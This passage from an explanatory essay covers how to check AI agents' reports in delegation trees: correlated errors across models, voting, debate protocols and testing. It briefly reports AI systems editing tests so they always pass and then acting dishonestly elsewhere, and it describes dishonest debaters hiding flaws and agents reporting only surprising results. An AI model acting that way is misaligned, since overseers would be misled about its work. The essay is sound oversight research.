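*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a puzzle where this happens. Red and blue checkers have to swap sides on a one-dimensional board, and the model again receives the strategy and makes one move at a time. It got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time, often because it miscounted a long row of checkers of the same colour. With a three-vote margin, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

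Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves ahead when its first answers disagreed, and counted predictions that started from the previous position. This raised the success rate with 13 checkers to 76%. Changing the starting point helped, although repeating the same question had not. The difficult moves also varied between models, so a mixture of models might have helped.

Neither puzzle requires combining separate findings, which is most of a parent's work in a delegation tree. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), agents divided decisions about value-added tax. When the work was divided most finely, 39 of the 46 failures began at the last step, where one agent had to reconcile the others' results. Two coarser divisions produced 34 failures each.

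### Different models, similar mistakes

A parent could ask models from several developers, hoping one will notice what another misses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for how often accurate models would agree just by being right.

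Shared errors make models poor at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their shared errors as correct. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge free-text answers. It accepted 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

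Studies of newer models have found much the same. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. By the formula given earlier for correlated reports, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Majority votes among equally accurate independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time, but the models' majority votes were right 72% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The study counted an answer as right if most of 100 people gave it, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements.

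Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of questions, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar comparison:

| Questions | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (second set) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
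| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because an operator may not know in advance which model is best. But the vote also did badly on the legal questions because the models tended to make the same mistakes. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. A persuasive falsehood in a delegation tree would win votes in the same way.

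Copies of one model, which make up many delegation trees, are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters and did no better together than one alone. Giving copies different reasoning strategies failed as a remedy on competition mathematics in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026).

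Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote can't produce a right answer if no voter has one. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2%. That share is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would suggest, though it rests on only 17 problems. An operator who measured only those correlations would therefore underestimate how often all the models fail together.

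The accuracy of checkers can matter more than their variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a child and its parent each accept 25% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families by one method, then 13% of false claims are accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.26, the average across families, this falls to 11%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would cut the 13% to 5.5%. In the actual tests, pairing models from different families made little consistent difference to how many false claims both accepted.

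The formula also shows how easily one can overrate a check. The parent in this example rejects 75% of false claims in general, but only 48% of those that have already fooled the child. In the worked model with very many reports per parent and a persuasive advantage *w* of 2, a check has to catch more than 50%.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. They show a model a claim and its opposite separately, and if it accepts both, it must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' general tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. The check can't expose a consistent mistake. A section reader who believes the drug caused the man's liver failure will accept that claim, reject its opposite and pass.

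Variety among models still helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a benchmark where the diverse groups also left more questions unanswered.

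### Paying an opponent to find the flaw

A vote gives the reader who noticed the missing hepatitis test no more weight than the readers who didn't, but in a debate she can try to change their minds. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in short statements before a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In a delegation tree, a parent could hear such a challenge before accepting a report.

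In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of model judges from 48% to 76%. Software marked each of the debaters' quotations that matched the story exactly, so judges could trust that the quoted words were in the story, though not that the debater had used them fairly. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, because both sides were persuasive and one of them was arguing for the truth.

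No one argues against an ordinary report, so its closest equivalent in these experiments is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier studies as finding that judges do worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

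Later results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' answers before and after a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% and GPT-5.2's from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. A parent needs some skill to benefit from a debate, and a weak one might be talked out of a correct view. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites earlier work in which debate was the most successful of four oversight games, but all four worked less well as the overseen model grew stronger.

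### Flaws that nobody can find

A debate about a complex claim can't examine every part of it. The debaters usually split the claim into smaller ones, pick one to dispute, split that one again, and stop when the judge can decide the remaining question. The debate therefore follows a single path down a tree of claims, which keeps the judge's work small but relies on the honest debater to choose the right path.

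Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Suppose she gives 100 steps to show that a drug destroys livers, and one step is false. Her opponent knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but can't tell which step to challenge. If he picks one at random, the judge finds it sound 99% of the time. An honest argument with 100 true steps would look the same, so the judge can't reject every long, difficult argument. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They thought it might also limit methods such as imitative amplification, because the parent in those methods also has to judge arguments that it sees only in pieces.

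Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by no longer requiring the opponent to find the error:

1. One agent, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, says how probable each subclaim is.
3. The prover picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

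In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being correct. If the prover doesn't know which step is false either, she can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong. Her argument then fails, because a 1% chance of error in each of 100 necessary steps makes the conclusion unreliable.

An honest prover could lose in the same way, even if all 100 of her steps were true. The method therefore works only for claims that have at least one stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument that relies on nine of twelve separate studies is fairly stable, because seven would still be a majority if two of the nine turned out to be wrong. The method may reject a true claim that has no stable argument, but an honest estimator can still defeat false claims.

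Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this only on average over many questions, and they assume that the estimator can do somewhat more computation than the prover. An earlier version of their main theorem used an incorrect definition of stability, which three of them later corrected.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler method with a guarantee for every question. The opponent either shows that an argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim to dispute. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and a debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all papers, or a quarter of those she counted as support. Checking one of the papers she counted, chosen at random, therefore has at least a 25% chance of exposing an error. If she says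 that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it. Her opponent would have to check all 50, so under the rules she loses for relying on a fragile argument.

The number of debates needed still rises steeply with depth. With three layers of such claims, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false subclaim, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of finding one. That is far fewer than the 970,299 subclaims at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each split. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

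These proofs assume that people judge the simplest claims correctly, so they offer no protection against a falsehood that convinces the judge at the bottom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the way a debater presents truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it. The method is safest when the debate ends in a fact that someone can look up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute that starts with a large change to a program and narrows to which version of a software library the company is running. In the hospital, the equivalent would be whether the 44-year-old man ever had a hepatitis test.

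### Running it, proving it or measuring it

A program passes or fails a test regardless of how convincing its author's description is. Such tests exist for software with specified behaviour and for problems with a known numerical answer. They can be incomplete, and an agent that controls its own tests can cheat. Li and colleagues note that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the tests to make them always pass. Some systems that learned to do this then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding. A parent should therefore run tests that the child can't change.

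Machine-checked proofs are stricter. A proof checker accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from fixed rules, so persuasive wording doesn't help an invalid proof pass. The method works only for statements that someone can write in a formal language, and a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the root asked. For example, a proof could confirm a property of the hospital's statistical method, but not that the drug is safe.

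To check claims about the physical world, the parent needs a measurement or an experiment. If the hospital kept some of the man's blood, a laboratory could test it for hepatitis. It is harder to find out how often the drug itself causes liver failure. If it did so in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 600 people would have a 6% chance of including at least one case. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 patients. The registry is large enough, but some cases may be missing from it.

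In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), AI agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while people checked whether the results made physical sense. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved two or more participants. These figures cover only the errors that somebody caught, so they don't measure how many misled the whole team.

Much delegated work has no such test. Models that check reasoning step by step have done best in mathematics, where steps have verifiable answers, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended agent work often lacks these. Li and colleagues give the example of a social science research agent that could compare hundreds of subgroups and report only the most surprising result. Its code would run without errors and its figures would be correct, so someone would have to judge whether the choice of analysis was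 reasonable. Forecasts can be tested, but often only after the decision that depends on them. Some past events can no longer be checked, and the cause of the man's liver failure may be one of them if nobody kept a sample of his blood.

The committee can only partly test whether the hospital should use the drug. It can measure how much the drug lowers blood pressure, how many strokes that prevents and how often patients' liver enzymes rise, but the chair can't determine by experiment how many reversible enzyme rises one prevented stroke is worth.
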